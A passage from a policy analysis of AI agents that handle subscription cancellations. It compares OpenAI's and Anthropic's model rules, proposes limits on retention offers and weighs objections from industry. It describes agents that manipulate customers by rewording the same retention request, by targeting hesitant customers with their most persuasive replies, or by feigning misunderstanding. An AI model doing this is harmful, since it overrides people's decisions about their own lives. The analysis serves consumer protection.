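Neither law specifically regulates how a companion responds to a goodbye. The break reminders also come too late for many manipulative replies. Someone who tries to leave after 15 minutes each evening and gets a guilt-inducing answer may never reach the three-hour mark. The crisis rules do more, but a company's procedure can still miss people who mention suicide indirectly.

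### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how the companies want their models to behave. Both matter for refusals because other companies, which Anthropic calls operators, build products on these models and give them instructions. The table compares the Model Spec as of December 2025 with the constitution published in January 2026.

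| Subject | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement and wellbeing | Support people's ties to others and don't encourage them to depend on the model | Be engaging only in the way a trusted person who cares about the user is |
| Autonomy | Point out a likely problem, then respect the user's final decision | Voice concerns, but respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives |
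| Persuasion | Don't steer users by manipulating them or hiding relevant facts | Use evidence and sound arguments, and appeal to emotion only where this is accurate and relevant |
| Stopping | Work within an agreed scope that includes a point at which to stop, and don't evade shutdown | Don't undermine legitimate efforts to correct the model or shut it down |
| Operators | Their instructions rank below OpenAI's highest-level rules | They can limit what the model helps with, but can't turn it against users' basic interests |

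The two documents agree on most of this. Anthropic's is more useful for someone trying to leave a service, because it lists things the model should do regardless of the operator's instructions. One is to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so they can look elsewhere. An operator could keep Claude from processing cancellations, but Claude should not pretend to misunderstand the request.

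The rules on stopping mainly concern human control over AI systems, such as a developer shutting down a model. They don't settle what should happen when a customer says "stop" but the operator has told the model to continue. The rules on autonomy and manipulation matter more in that case.

Developers' rules don't protect users the way a law does. The companies can change them, and a user who gets a manipulative reply usually can't enforce them in court. An operator can also choose a model whose developer has no such rules.

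### When a customer says "cancel"

Suppose a streaming service replaces its cancellation page with an AI agent. A customer writes "cancel", and the service wants to keep them. The table combines the strictest parts of these rules, and not every company has to follow all of them today.

| What the customer writes | What the agent may ask or offer | What it must then do |
|---|---|---|
| "Cancel", with two plans on the account | Which plan they mean | Cancel the plan they name |
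| "Cancel", with one plan | One offer, with a cancel button beside it | Cancel if they press the button or repeat the request |
| "Cancel, and no offers please" | Nothing, apart from any identity check it needs | Cancel immediately |
| "No, just cancel", after an offer | Nothing | Cancel, and confirm when access and charges end |
| "What would half price get me?" | Details of the cheaper plan | Wait for a clear choice, and keep the cancel button in view |

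None of the laws sets the limit at one offer. The ban in the proposed EU act applies to "persistent" requests, so courts might allow a second. California's law limits how a company presents an offer, and the 2023 FTC proposal would have required permission before the first one. A single offer is still the sensible limit, because the customer usually learns nothing new from a second.

The agent could avoid most of the problem by cancelling the plan before offering another. It might write, "Your plan ends on January 14, and we won't charge you again. If the price was the problem, we also have a plan with adverts for half as much. You don't need to reply." The customer can still take the cheaper plan, but doesn't have to refuse it in order to leave.

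It may also ask why the customer is leaving, as long as cancellation doesn't depend on the answer. An optional question after the confirmation will get fewer replies than a compulsory one before it, but people who only want to get past a compulsory question often pick any answer.

### What rules about screens miss

Many rules on cancellation are written for pages and buttons, where a regulator can count clicks or compare the size of two buttons. In a conversation, cancelling may take no clicks and still require ten messages.

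An agent can also repeat a request in different words. It might ask what went wrong, then whether a pause would help, then whether the customer has seen next month's films, each time prompting the customer to reconsider the same decision. A ban on repeated requests will work in conversation only if regulators look at what the agent is asking for rather than its wording.

Evidence is also harder to collect. A website may show every customer the same three cancellation pages, but an agent can answer each customer differently and give its most persuasive replies to those who hesitate, which a few screenshots won't reveal. Regulators would need to send many test cancellations, as researchers did with goodbyes to companion apps, and vary what the customer says.

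A useful measure would be the number of messages between the first clear "cancel" and the confirmation. If the typical customer needs two messages but one in ten needs eight, a regulator should read the longer conversations. The measure should include customers who never got a confirmation, since they may have given up.

In its 2025 consultation, the EU named chatbots in customer service as an issue, according to Lewis Silkin (2025). The proposed right to reach a human would help customers whose agent keeps misunderstanding them. The Commission could also add new manipulative designs to the banned list without another law. But Sibony and colleagues say it remains to be examined whether the proposal protects consumers well enough where AI agents are involved.

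### Objections from industry

Magazine and newspaper publishers depend heavily on subscriptions. In response to the EU consultation, the groups that represent them, EMMA and ENPA (2025), argue that asking a customer to pay is a sale and not manipulation. They add that existing law can already deal with nagging, and cite a recent German court ruling. They are right about the first request, because a newspaper has to be able to ask readers to subscribe, but their argument is much weaker when a reader has already declined four times.

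DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a technology industry association, wanted better enforcement and clearer guidance instead of a new act. New rules cost companies money because they have to redesign their interfaces and keep records. The FTC lost its cancellation rule because of how it handled the question of costs. But Domínguez de Olazábal cites the Commission's estimate that its proposals could prevent €13.7 billion in harm to consumers each year, including the value of lost time. The Commission was arguing for its own proposals, so the figure needs independent checking.

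There is good evidence that companies have often ignored the existing rules. According to Computer Weekly's *EU law could usher in transformative change to digital ecosystems*, a 2022 study for the Commission found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the websites and apps most popular with EU consumers. The study counted dark patterns of any kind, so it doesn't show how many stopped users from refusing. It was also done before the DSA applied.

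A later investigation suggests that the DSA did not solve the problem. In May 2025, the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom examined Facebook, Snapchat, TikTok, Shein, Zalando and Booking.com. EDRi's *New research shows online platforms use manipulative design to influence users* (2025) says the findings point to possible breaches of Article 25. These findings come from a campaign group, not a court, and a sample of six platforms can't show how common the problem is.

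This evidence supports DIGITALEUROPE's call for better enforcement, but it doesn't show that the current law is good enough. A rule is hard to enforce if each violation takes years to prove, however many staff a regulator has. The proposed act partly addresses this, because the Commission can enforce a regulation itself but not a directive.

Models also don't always follow their developers' own rules. Recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic still failed many of the deliberately difficult checks by Huang and colleagues. A company that uses such a model to handle cancellations therefore can't rely on the developer's document and has to test its own agent, with its own instructions, on customers who say no.
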